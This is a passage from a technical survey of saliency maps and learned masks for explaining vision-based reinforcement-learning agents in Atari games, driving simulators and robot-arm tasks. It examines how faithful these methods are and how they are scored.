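Their evidence is that the maps varied with what the agents had learned. One Seaquest agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot whatever appeared to its left or right. Its guided backpropagation map was bright on fish at that depth and almost dark on fish elsewhere, a distinction an edge detector would not make. They also developed a variant of Grad-CAM that uses guided backpropagation's rule for derivatives. It highlighted game objects after 325 training episodes, whereas learning was visible in the rewards only after about 1,500.

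These observations are useful, but Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and they list no experiment with scrambled weights. The agent's fish may also have differed in brightness or in how close they were. Running the weight check on the same agents would have tested their claim directly.

Later work on image classifiers gives them some support. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy, even though it did worse on the weight check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the weight check on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original failure may therefore be partly due to images with a single object, where any network has to use roughly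 the same region.

The results were less encouraging for explaining actions. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to highlight a particular fish when the agent swam towards or away from it, but found no visible link between the map and the action. The agent that stayed at a fixed depth never learned to surface, yet its guided backpropagation map highlighted the oxygen bar when oxygen ran out. They conclude that recognising a feature is different from knowing what to do about it. Gradient-based maps seem useful for finding faults in a network, but this study gives no evidence that they explain why an agent chose one action over another.

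### Unfamiliar images and single frames

Both ways of degrading the input create images the agent never saw in training. In the benchmark, agents sometimes gave a fully hidden frame a higher value than the real one, so uncovering the important pixels could lower the output. A faithful map may therefore score badly because of how the agent responds to unfamiliar images.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes two remedies from image classification. One is to remove the highest-scored pixels from the training images and retrain the network, so that it gets used to the gaps. The other is to fill the gaps with more realistic content. Retraining suits agents poorly because a retrained agent may learn a different strategy and reach different parts of the game. Editing the game state avoids drawing impossible pixels but requires a separate experiment for each claim.

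The tests also measure the output for one frame, while an agent's action affects every later frame. A region could strongly affect an action that makes no difference to the result, or slightly affect one that decides the game. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) compared effects on actions with effects on results for a robot controlled by camera images and written instructions. They divided 30 simulated tasks into phases and the inputs into four kinds: two camera views, readings of the robot's own position, and the instruction. They ranked each combination of phase and input by how much replacing that input during that phase changed the next action, and again by how much it affected success when the robot repeated the whole task.

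To compare the rankings, the researchers replaced the top-ranked inputs and reran the tasks. The loss of success, measured as an area under a curve, was 0.81 for the ranking based on whole tasks, 0.67 for the one based on the next action and 0.28 for a random ranking. Sensitivity at a single moment, which the next-action ranking used, was therefore a fairly good guide but missed some of what mattered. The comparison favours the whole-task ranking, because that ranking was based on the same outcome as the test.

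Whole-task rankings also require many runs. Five phases give 20 combinations, and the method needs 2,688 runs of a single task to rank them. Ranking the 256 patches of a blur map separately for each phase of a game would take far more.

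## Continuous actions: steering angles and robot arms

Blur saliency compares an Atari agent's logits before and after blurring part of the image. A steering network outputs a single real number instead of logits, and a robot arm may need one number for every joint. Altering a region of the image and running the network again still works, but someone has to decide what counts as a big change in the output.

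### Three ways to score the change

Suppose the policy draws each action dimension $k$, such as steering or throttle, from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation, or spread, $\sigma_k$. Let $\mu'_k$ and $\sigma'_k$ be the outputs for the altered image. Using means instead of logits in the score of Greydanus and colleagues gives half the squared change in mean action:

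$$S_{\text{sq}}=\tfrac12\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu'_k)^2$$

Using the mean action instead of the logits removes one fault of the original score, which can be nonzero when every logit rises by the same amount, even though this leaves an Atari policy unchanged. A change in the mean action does change what the agent does. However, the score now depends on the units of each action. Measuring the steering angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its part of the score by about 3,300, although the car drives exactly as before.

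The second option is the signed change, with a separate map for each dimension:

$$S_k=\mu_k-\mu'_k$$

If positive steering means left, a positive signed score means that the region makes the car steer further left. Suppose hiding the left edge of the road makes the car steer 0.1 further left, and hiding the right edge makes it steer 0.1 further right. Both edges have a squared score of 0.005, but the left edge has a signed score of −0.1 and the right edge 0.1, which shows that each edge makes the car steer away from it.

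The signed change also keeps the unit of the output, as Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues recommend for explaining real-valued predictions in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021). They add that explaining such predictions requires a reference value. The boundary between two classes is a natural reference for a classifier, but a steering angle has no equivalent. If the car steers at 0.3 on a bend, comparing that output with 0 explains why the car turns at all, while comparing it with 0.25 explains why it turns that sharply. A perturbation-based map uses the network's output for the altered image as the reference.

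The third option compares the whole distributions. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) defines saliency for actor-critic agents as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action distributions before and after the alteration. For one Gaussian dimension, following the formula in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this is

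$$D_k=\ln\frac{\sigma'_k}{\sigma_k}+\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu'_k)^2}{2\sigma_k'^2}-\frac12$$

and independent dimensions add up. If the spread stays the same, only the change in the mean is left, divided by twice the variance:

$$D_k=\frac{(\mu_k-\mu'_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

In this made-up example, hiding a region shifts steering and throttle by the same amount, but the policy's steering has a much smaller spread.

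| Action | Change in mean | Spread | Half the squared change | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 4.5 |
| Throttle | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.0018 | 0.045 |

The steering moves by three times its spread, so most of the new angles would have been unusual before. The throttle moves by less than a third of its spread. KL has no unit, so the score is the same whether angles are in degrees or radians. It also changes when only the spread changes. If the mean stays the same and the spread doubles, the KL score is 0.32 and the other two scores are zero.

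The drawback is that the spread exists mainly to let the agent explore during training. A small spread may mean that precise steering matters, or only that the agent now explores less. Users often run the trained agent on its mean action, and then the spread has no effect on what it does. A deterministic policy has no spread, so *SHIRO* (2022) uses the noise added for exploration instead, but the scale of the map then depends on the chosen noise level. For a driving agent, signed maps of steering and throttle are probably the easiest to check, because they predict which way the car will move.

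### Outputs near their limits

Steering and throttle have limits, and many policies enforce them with tanh, which squashes any number $u$ to between −1 and 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, does this. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, notes that tanh multiplies any gradient passing through it by $1-a^2$, where $a=\tanh(u)$ is the action. This factor is 0.19 at $|a|=0.9$ and 0.02 at $|a|=0.99$.

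A gradient-based map of steering is therefore almost black when the car is near full lock. If steering is the only output, rescaling restores the pattern, because the slope of tanh scales every pixel by the same factor. But in a map that adds up several outputs, those near their limits contribute almost nothing. Outputs are often this close to their limits. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), 46.4 percent of the samples from a trained SAC policy fell where the slope of tanh was below 0.05.

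Perturbation-based maps are affected too. If hiding a region lowers $u$ from 0.5 to −0.5, the action changes by 0.92, but if it lowers $u$ from 3 to 2, the action changes by only 0.03. The KL score is the same in both cases if the spread of $u$ is the same, because applying the same reversible function to two distributions doesn't change the divergence between them. The change in $a$ is the right measure of what the car does, but the change in $u$ is better for finding what the network responded to.

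### Critics that take the action as an input

A DQN outputs one value per action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many actions. A critic for continuous control usually takes the action as a second input and outputs a single value, $Q(s,a)$. To map it, one has to hold the action fixed while the image changes. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, do this by taking the derivative of $Q(s,a)$ with respect to the image for a given $a$. If the actor could choose a new action for each altered image, the derivative would have a second term:

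$$\frac{d}{ds}Q(s,\mu(s))=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\frac{d\mu}{ds}$$

The second term depends partly on the actor. It is near zero when the actor has found the best action and that action is strictly within the limits, but not when the action is at a limit or the actor is poorly trained.

Holding one action fixed can also hide the reason for choosing it. Suppose a car swerves around a cone. Swerving has a value of 8 with or without the cone, while driving straight has a value of 0 with the cone and 10 without it. A map of the value of swerving is therefore dark over the cone, even though the cone is why the car swerves. Mapping the value of swerving minus the value of driving straight, with both actions held fixed, reveals the cone because the difference is 8 with it and −2 without it.

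Bertoin and colleagues used their maps for training. They kept only the highest-scored pixels and penalised the critic if removing the rest of the image changed its value. A second training task made the network predict the map from an altered copy of the image. On five simulated control tasks with unfamiliar video in the background, their agents scored 748 on average, against 468 for the next-best method. The gain suggests that the highlighted pixels were useful. But the training also pushed the critic to rely on whatever the maps highlighted, so we can't infer from this result how faithful the maps of ordinary critics are.

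### PilotNet and the shift test

Some of the earliest tests of saliency maps for steering used networks trained by imitation to copy a human driver's steering, with no reward or critic. One was NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steers a real car. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes how PilotNet learned from images of the road paired with the driver's steering. The training data also included images that simulated a car off-centre or pointing the wrong way, paired with steering that would bring it back. The network outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, so the output is near zero on a straight road and grows as the bend tightens.

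Their map uses neither derivatives nor altered images. It starts at the last of five convolutional layers and works down:

1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which gives one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the top grid to the size of the grid below and multiply the two, cell by cell.
3. Enlarge the result and multiply it by the next grid down, and so on to the input image.
4. Rescale the final grid to between 0 and 1.

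A pixel is bright if the features at its location were active in every layer. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its side. They left out a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as Bojarski and colleagues knew, was not in the training data.

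However, the map does not use the three layers that turn these features into a steering command, so scrambling their weights would ruin the steering without changing the map. The map therefore shows where the network detected features, but determining whether those features affect the steering requires a separate test.

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the salient pixels control the steering. They selected the pixels above a brightness threshold in the saliency map and extended this region by 30 pixels, because units in higher layers respond to larger areas of the image. Then they shifted the salient region, the rest of the image or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in the steering output $1/r$ over 200 images. Shifting the salient region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest had a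 much smaller effect.

The test improves on blurring or covering because a shifted lane marking still looks like a lane marking, and because shifting the whole image gives a reference for how large the response could be. Its main weakness is the 30-pixel margin, which turns even a single bright pixel into a region 61 pixels wide. Bojarski and colleagues do not report how much of the image the extended regions covered. If these regions covered most of the road, shifting them would have much the same effect as shifting the whole image, regardless of the map's quality. Shifting regions of the same size chosen at random or by an edge detector would have shown how much the map contributed.

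The test also moves all the salient objects together, so it supports the claim that the highlighted regions jointly control the steering, but not the more specific claims about bushes or construction vehicles. To test the claim about bushes, for example, one would have to shift only the bushes.

### Removing one region at a time

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) did test regions separately. Its network also learned by imitation, from about 16 hours of human driving, and it too predicts $1/r$. An attention module divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight before using them to steer. The module did not make the network noticeably less accurate. On one dataset, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention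 and 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it.

The weights already form a map, but a high weight only means that a cell's features were passed on, and later layers may not use them. To find the regions that mattered, Kim and Canny scattered 500 points over the image, more densely where the weights were high, and grouped them into blobs. They set the pixels in one blob to zero, ran the network again, and kept the blob only if the output changed. On the two datasets for which they report results, 62 and 58 percent of the blobs had no effect and were removed.

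This is useful evidence against reading attention weights as an explanation, since most of the highlighted regions made no difference on their own. The exact percentages are less informative because the paper doesn't specify how large an effect had to be to count. Its method section also describes the criterion as a loss of accuracy compared with the human driver. Under that criterion, the map could omit a misleading shadow that changes the steering, because the network steers more accurately without it.

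Testing one blob at a time also misses redundancy, as it did in Pong. If the network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the filter would then discard both. Removing pairs of blobs would reveal this redundancy. The filter also can't add a region that the attention map left out.

### A rally agent that learned by reinforcement

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by reinforcement in the game World Rally Championship 6. It used A3C, the algorithm behind the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues, and received an 84-by-84 image and the car's speed. The reward at each step was

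$$R=v(\cos\alpha-d)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\alpha$ the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ the distance from the middle of the road. After 140 million steps on 29.6 kilometres of track, the agent averaged 73 kilometres per hour and hit something about 5.4 times per kilometre.

Jaritz and colleagues divided the agent's controls into 32 discrete combinations, such as a steering value with half throttle, rather than using continuous actions. The policy gave each combination a probability, and they used guided backpropagation to produce a saliency map for the chosen one. The maps were bright along the edges of the road in several kinds of scenery. Jaritz and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to detect road edges and relied on them for control.

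They did not test whether the agent relies on the road edges. It plausibly does, since an agent rewarded for staying in the middle of the road needs to know where the edges are. But Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation can act much like an edge detector, and the edges of a road are also edges in the image. The maps would probably have looked similar if the agent had relied on something else. PilotNet's shift test would suit this agent well, because moving the road edges sideways would show whether the steering follows them.

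A map of one combination also doesn't isolate steering, because hiding a region may only move probability from full to half throttle. With discrete controls, one can still calculate an average steering value,

$$\bar u=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,u_a$$

where $u_a$ is the steering in combination $a$, and map the signed change in $\bar u$. Changes that affect only the throttle then cancel out.

### Robot arms and the average image

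Blurring was meant to avoid adding anything to the image that the network could mistake for an object. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* describes agents for which this failed. They controlled two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, and had to bring the hand within 10 centimetres of a red ball. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and no other reward. Every agent saw a 64-by-64 colour image, and some also received proprioception (readings of the arm's joints).

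Half of the training set-ups used domain randomisation. At every step, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the target, to teach the agent to cope with unfamiliar scenes. All the agents had an LSTM and were trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

When the researchers made blur maps, some agents confused the blurred patch with the target. A blurred bit of table may look enough like a ball to attract the arm, which makes the map bright where there is nothing of interest. A signed map could expose this error, because hiding the real target should make the arm less likely to move to that spot, while a patch that resembles a target should make it more likely.

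The researchers instead averaged many frames from their standard tests and filled a circular patch, 5 pixels in radius, with the same part of the average image. The target appeared in a different place in each test, so it mostly fades out of the average, and the patch shows what is usually there. This method requires a fixed camera, because averaging frames from a moving car would blur the road and sky into an image that resembles no real scene.

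As with the rally agent, the outputs were discrete. The researchers divided each action dimension into five steps and scored the change in logits as the distance between the old and new values. They report that KL divergence gave similar-looking maps.

With the average image, the Jaco maps were bright over the target and dark almost everywhere else. Most Fetch agents' maps were also bright over the gripper, which suggests that the agents used the camera to locate it. This included an agent that had exact joint readings and so didn't need the camera for this. When the researchers added a second object, such as a yellow ball or a red cube, the maps were bright over that object for Fetch agents trained without randomisation and mostly dark there for agents trained with it.

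The researchers also measured how often each kind of agent reached the target with the extra object present. For the red cube, the maps were a poor guide:

| Agent | Cube on the map | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, randomised, camera only | Dark | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomised, camera and joints | Bright | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Jaco, not randomised, camera only | Bright | 99.5% | 27.4% |
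| Jaco, not randomised, camera and joints | Faint | 99.5% | 25.8% |

The success rate fell more for the Fetch agent with the dark cube than for the one with the bright cube. It fell about the same amount for the two Jaco agents, although their maps were very different. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the percentages are averages over several training runs and the maps come from the best run of each kind. But the researchers also tested the best runs with the cube in nine different places, and agents with different maps still had similar success rates: 50 and 49 percent for the two Fetch agents, and 18 and 20 percent for the two Jaco agents.

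Another test made the robot invisible. The success rate of the randomised Fetch agent with joint readings, whose map had shown no sign of the gripper, fell from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. The agent may have been reacting to a strange image. It may also have used the sight of the arm in a way the map missed, since a small patch hides only part of the arm and the rest still shows where the hand is. Using the average image removed a false target from the maps, but it did not make them reliable predictors of what would disturb the agent.

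### Scoring a hidden layer

Beylier and colleagues ran a colour test in Breakout that linked a high share of saliency on the bricks to fragile play. Their method traces saliency back from the network's last hidden layer, so it can be applied to a policy with many continuous outputs without combining actions that have different units or spreads.

Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, runs in two stages. It first divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer and keeps the fewest neurons that together account for at least 90 percent of the total. It then divides each of these neurons' activity among the pixels. The profile value of an object $o$ adds up its pixels' scores, weights each neuron by its contribution to the output, and averages over a set of images $X$:

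$$h(o)=\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of neurons kept, $R_k$ is neuron $k$'s contribution to the output, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is pixel $p$'s contribution to that neuron. The output therefore still affects the result through $R_k$.

It has no such role in the version of blur saliency that Beylier and colleagues used as a check. If $F$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, this score is

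$$S=\tfrac12\left\|F(I)-F(I')\right\|^2$$

A saliency score based only on the activations of the last hidden layer treats a neuron that strongly affects the action the same as one that the output layer ignores. In A2C and PPO agents, the actor and critic share this layer, so an object that is bright in the saliency map may matter only to the value estimate. Such scores are better for finding what a network has encoded than for explaining an action.

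Beylier and colleagues chose relevance propagation because it gives sharp maps and needs far fewer runs of the network than blurring. In their version of Pong, it placed most of its scores on objects, while plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and blur saliency each placed more than 60 percent on the background. They take this as support for their choice, but a network may well use the background, and a method that tends to highlight distinct objects will do better on this measure whether or not it is more faithful to the network.

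Object size affects the profiles too. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share of the saliency was much higher, even in an untrained network. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing the ball with the paddle.

### Following the maps through training

Beylier and colleagues repeatedly computed the profiles for the same 50 images during training, so any change must come from the network's weights. In Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' performance improved noticeably. In one-ball and two-ball Pong, it moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally, as play improved, to the agent's own paddle.

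In Breakout, the DQN agents' saliency later shifted back towards the bricks. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer, which stores the past experience DQN learns from, was the cause. They trained agents with buffers of 100 to a million steps. With the larger buffers, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25 to 60 percent, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN. The DQN results make the original colour test more convincing, because the link between brick saliency and fragility also appears within a single algorithm. But the evidence still comes from three agents per setting, and the buffer may affect fragility independently of the bricks' share.

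The visuomotor experiments used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Unlike the rally and robot-arm agents, these PPO agents output one real number per muscle, passed through tanh. An output of zero leaves the muscle's activation unchanged, so zero is a natural reference value for relevance propagation. In one task, the agent used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Saliency on the joint readings rose first, while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and saliency on the camera image rose later, once most of the reward came from parking.

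In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the agent had to press the matching one of four buttons. The joint readings had a larger share of the saliency than the image. The buttons never moved, so Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where to reach and no longer needed to see them. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. After 50 million steps, the buttons had a larger share of the saliency in these agents than in those trained with fixed buttons ($p=0.009$). The paper calls the test a paired t-test, but the reported effect size and p-value match a test for two separate groups, which is the appropriate test. With a plain gradient map, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant at the 1 percent level.

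The result fits the idea that fixed buttons make vision less necessary, but the agents with fixed buttons were also more skilled, scoring 76.4 on average against −4.5 for those with moving buttons. Saliency shifts a great deal during training, so the extra saliency on the buttons may reflect unfinished learning. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and watch where the arm goes. If it reaches for the old positions, the agents had memorised them.

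## Duckietown: learning a mask for a driving policy

SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network) hides as much of the frame as it can while keeping the agent's action the same, rather than blurring one region at a time. The part that stays visible is the explanation. Wenjie Shi and colleagues at Tsinghua University published the method in 2020 and revised the paper in 2021. The journal version is dated May 2022, according to *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies*, the Duckietown simulator project's page about the work.

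Shi and colleagues applied SSINet to Atari agents and to agents that drive in Duckietown, a simulated town where a small car with one camera follows a loop of road. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the driving task. The agent receives a 120-by-160-pixel colour image and outputs two real numbers between −1 and 1, one for forward speed and one for steering. It earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right side of the lane, and loses reward for getting too close to obstacles or leaving the road.

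Shi and colleagues object that blur maps are coarse and miss the shape of features. This is true of thin features such as lane markings, which a blur map shows as broad bands. A blur map of a Duckietown frame also takes 768 extra runs of the network when every fifth pixel is scored, while a trained SSINet produces a mask in a single pass.

### How SSINet learns a mask

Training has two stages, one for the agent and one for the mask:

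1. Train an agent with PPO, SAC or TD3. (TD3 is an algorithm for continuous control that learns a deterministic policy with the help of two critics.)
2. Let the trained agent drive, and store the frames it sees with the actions it takes.
3. Freeze the agent's weights. Attach a decoder to the agent's encoder, the part that turns a frame into features. The decoder turns those features into a mask, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
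4. Multiply each stored frame by its mask, run the frozen agent on the result and compare the new action with the stored one. Adjust only the decoder.

The Duckietown example in the released code, *SSINet* by shiwj16, uses 50,000 stored frames. Nobody has to label the frames, because the agent's own actions serve as the targets.

The mask has to meet two conditions, which Saulières lists as maximum behaviour resemblance and minimum region retaining. The agent should act on the masked frame as it did on the full one, and the mask should keep as little of the frame as possible. If $s_i$ is a stored frame, $a_i$ the agent's action, $m_i$ the mask and $\pi$ the frozen policy, the loss is, up to constant factors,

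$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|\pi(s_i\odot m_i)-a_i\|^2+\lambda\|m_i\|_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared change in the action. The second penalizes every visible pixel by adding up the mask's values, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The value of $\lambda$ controls the size of the mask. Suppose, for example, that we measure the mask's size as a fraction of the frame, and a region covers 5 percent of the frame. With $\lambda=0.02$, including the region in the mask adds a penalty of 0.001, so the mask should include it only if hiding it would change the steering by more than $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.03. With $\lambda=0.08$, the threshold is about 0.06. A region that changes the steering by 0.05 would therefore be in the mask with $\lambda=0.02$ but not with $\lambda=0.08$, even though the agent is the same.

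The example commands from shiwj16 set the weight to 0.02 for Duckietown and 0.005 for Atari. No value is correct, because the two terms have different units. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, raise this objection to earlier masks for image classifiers. They instead find the best mask of a fixed area, then look for the smallest area that keeps the output above a chosen level. For a driving agent, one could look for the smallest mask that keeps the steering within 0.05 of its original value. One would still have to choose this tolerance, but unlike the weight, it has a clear meaning.

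The brightness of a kept region is also hard to interpret. A mask value of 0.3 means that the agent receives those pixels at 30 percent of their brightness. If the agent can still follow a bright white line at that level, training can reduce the mask penalty by dimming the line, while a fainter but less important feature may have to stay at full brightness. A learned mask may therefore understate the importance of high-contrast objects, which blur saliency tends to favour.

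### What is enough and what makes a difference

A learned mask shows what is sufficient for an action, while a blur map shows what the action is sensitive to. Suppose a car on a bend steers at 0.3 if either the left or the right lane marking is visible, and at 0 if neither is. Blurring one marking at a time doesn't change the steering, so both are dark on the blur map. The smallest mask that preserves the steering keeps one marking and hides the other.

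The two can also differ in the opposite direction. If a shadow on the left pushes the steering by 0.1 and a shadow on the right pushes it back by 0.1, hiding both leaves the action unchanged.

| What affects the steering | Blur map | Smallest mask that preserves the action |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two markings is enough | Both markings dark | One marking bright |
| Two shadows cancel out | Both shadows bright | Both shadows dark |

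Neither answer is wrong, but both are easy to misread. The agent could have used the hidden marking just as well, but a person looking at the mask would probably conclude that the agent ignores it.

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a similar masking network for image classifiers. They distinguish the smallest sufficient region from the smallest destroying region, which is the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification. For a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region showed part of a single seal, and the classifier was still more than 90 percent confident. The destroying region was much larger. In the example of the two markings, the destroying region would include both.

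Their loss therefore has a term for each, but SSINet's has only the one for sufficiency. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, a later masking network that adds a second condition for agents with discrete actions. If the agent sees only what the mask left out, every action should be about equally likely. This would force the mask to keep both markings. The condition is harder to apply to steering because no angle represents "no information", and even an angle of 0 is a decision to drive straight.

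### Removing lines from the road

Yang and colleagues tested SSINet's masks by removing one line at a time from the Duckietown road and letting the trained agent drive. The road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle, and the masks highlighted all three. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the agent did about as well without the yellow line as with all three lines. It did slightly worse without the left white line, and its return fell sharply without the right white line.

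The lane has a constant width, so any one of these lines is enough to work out where the others are. The agent evidently did not make full use of this, since it could not cope without the right line. A line that is redundant in the image may therefore still matter to the policy, and finding out which lines the agent can do without requires removing them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the highlight on the yellow line is redundant, and blame the goal of matching actions. In their example, steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids an oncoming car equally well and earns the same reward, but SSINet treats the difference as an error. Their own method, RL-in-RL, trains the mask so that the agent's reward stays the same instead of its action:

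$$\tilde r=-D\big(R(s,\pi(s)),\,R(s,\pi(s\odot m))\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $D$ measures the difference between two rewards. The simulator's reward has no usable derivative, so the mask is trained by reinforcement learning, with $\tilde r$ as its reward. The resulting masks mostly highlighted the right white line, and the left one when no other line was in view. Masks trained by the same procedure to match actions highlighted the yellow line again, which shows that the goal, not the training procedure, made the difference.

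But a line can affect the steering without affecting the return, and SSINet's masks are supposed to show what affects the steering. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the yellow line does affect it. The agent's actions on masked frames differed more from its actions on full frames when the road had no yellow line, and less when it had two extra yellow lines. Yang and colleagues accept that matching actions helps people predict the agent's next action. The reward masks are better for finding what the agent needs in order to drive well, at least over the short time over which the reward is measured. A single steering command hardly changes the reward at the same step, so a one-step mask may leave out things that matter later. When they matched rewards over ten steps, the highlights reached further down the road.

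They also trained a new agent on a road without the yellow line, and the action-matching mask for this agent still highlighted the line. They take this as further proof that the highlight is false, because a line the agent never saw in training could not affect its decisions. This does not follow, because a network that has learned to respond to white lines may well respond to a yellow one the first time it sees it. Comparing this agent's steering in the same scene with and without the yellow line would show whether the line affects its decisions.

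### Do learned masks beat blur maps?

To compare methods on Atari, Yang and colleagues multiplied each frame by its map and let the agent play with only the masked frames. These are the average returns over five random seeds:

| Game | SSINet mask | Blur map | Gradient-based map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

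Agents with blur maps earned between 63 and 78 percent of the reward they earned with SSINet masks. The test favours SSINet, however, because SSINet is trained to preserve the agent's behaviour when the frame is multiplied by the mask. A blur map holds squared changes in the output, which were not designed as brightness levels, and multiplying a frame by them dims everything except the few strongest regions.

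Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with blur saliency in six environments and found that the gap varied widely by task. In Enduro, the agent chose the same action on 98.7 percent of frames masked by VisionMask, but on only 27.4 percent of frames masked by a blur map. In a simulated highway, the figures were 98.1 and 92.7 percent. RISE still reached 90.3 percent in Enduro with almost uniform maps, so preserving the action means little unless the mask is also small.

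Their insertion test is fairer to blur saliency, because it uses only a map's ranking of the pixels. VisionMask scored best in all six environments, by a wide margin in Ms. Pac-Man (62.8 against 14.2) and a narrow one on the highway (25.8 against 24.7). So the learned masks do seem better at finding a set of pixels that together preserve the action.

### What a black background tells the agent

Multiplying a pixel by zero makes it black, and black pixels can still affect the agent's driving. On a road, the border between a kept region and the black around it could look like a lane marking, much as blurred patches looked like the target to some robot-arm agents. The decoder may then learn to draw masks whose outlines make the agent steer correctly.

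Dabkowski and Gal made a mask that changed a photograph of a cat in a way almost invisible to a person but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat. To prevent such masks, they added a penalty for masks that are not smooth. They also filled the hidden areas with a blurred copy of the image half of the time, and with a random colour plus noise otherwise, so that the masking network could not rely on one kind of filling.

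For Super Mario Bros., Zuo and colleagues tried four fillings. A typical background colour gave an insertion score of 67.5, compared with 56.9 for blur and 51.7 for black. But black had the best deletion score, so the ranking depends on the test.

A mask can also reveal the answer through its choice of which pixels to leave visible. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train a masking network together with the network that reads its output. One of these methods classified handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy from a single visible pixel. The masking network had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position for the second network to read.

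Freezing the agent prevents this kind of cooperation because the agent can't learn a code, but the decoder could still exploit the agent's existing responses. SSINet's decoder works from features of the complete frame, so it could detect an obstacle, hide it, and leave visible a piece of road that happens to make the agent swerve by the right amount. The action would match the original, but the mask would omit the obstacle that caused it. A simple check would be to multiply the mask by a plain grey image. If the agent still steers correctly, the mask's shape is conveying the action. Training a new agent on the masked frames would be a poor check because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, a retrained network can learn the code.

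### Scoring masks against what people expect

Shi and colleagues evaluated masks with two metrics. The feature overlapping rate measures how well the mask covers the features that are truly relevant to the task, and the background elimination rate measures how much of the rest it removes. Taken as simple fractions, with $M$ the pixels the mask keeps, $T$ the relevant pixels and $B$ the background, they are

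$$\text{FOR}=\frac{|M\cap T|}{|T|},\qquad \text{BER}=1-\frac{|M\cap B|}{|B|}$$

A mask that keeps everything has an overlapping rate of 100 percent and an elimination rate of 0 percent, so judging a mask requires both rates. Even together, they can make a mask look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 of the 19,200 pixels in a Duckietown frame belong to lane markings, and a mask keeps 800 of these and 1,820 background pixels. Its overlapping rate is 80 percent and its elimination rate is 90 percent, but about 70 percent of the pixels it keeps are background.

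The bigger problem is that $T$ depends on a person deciding which features are relevant, and that person knows what a good driver should watch but not what this network uses. If an agent steers by the edge of the grass, a faithful mask highlights the grass and scores badly on both metrics, while a method that simply outlines lane markings scores well. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem in their hint-pixel test by building agents with a known shortcut.

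Shi himself later made a similar point with Huang and colleagues in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which criticises *Exploratory Not Explanatory* for emphasising agreement with human inspection when the aim is to find the regions that models rely on. The same objection applies to the two metrics. The 2021 paper extends SSINet's idea to recurrent agents by training masks to preserve a whole sequence of actions, giving less weight to later actions.

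### Different agents and unfamiliar roads

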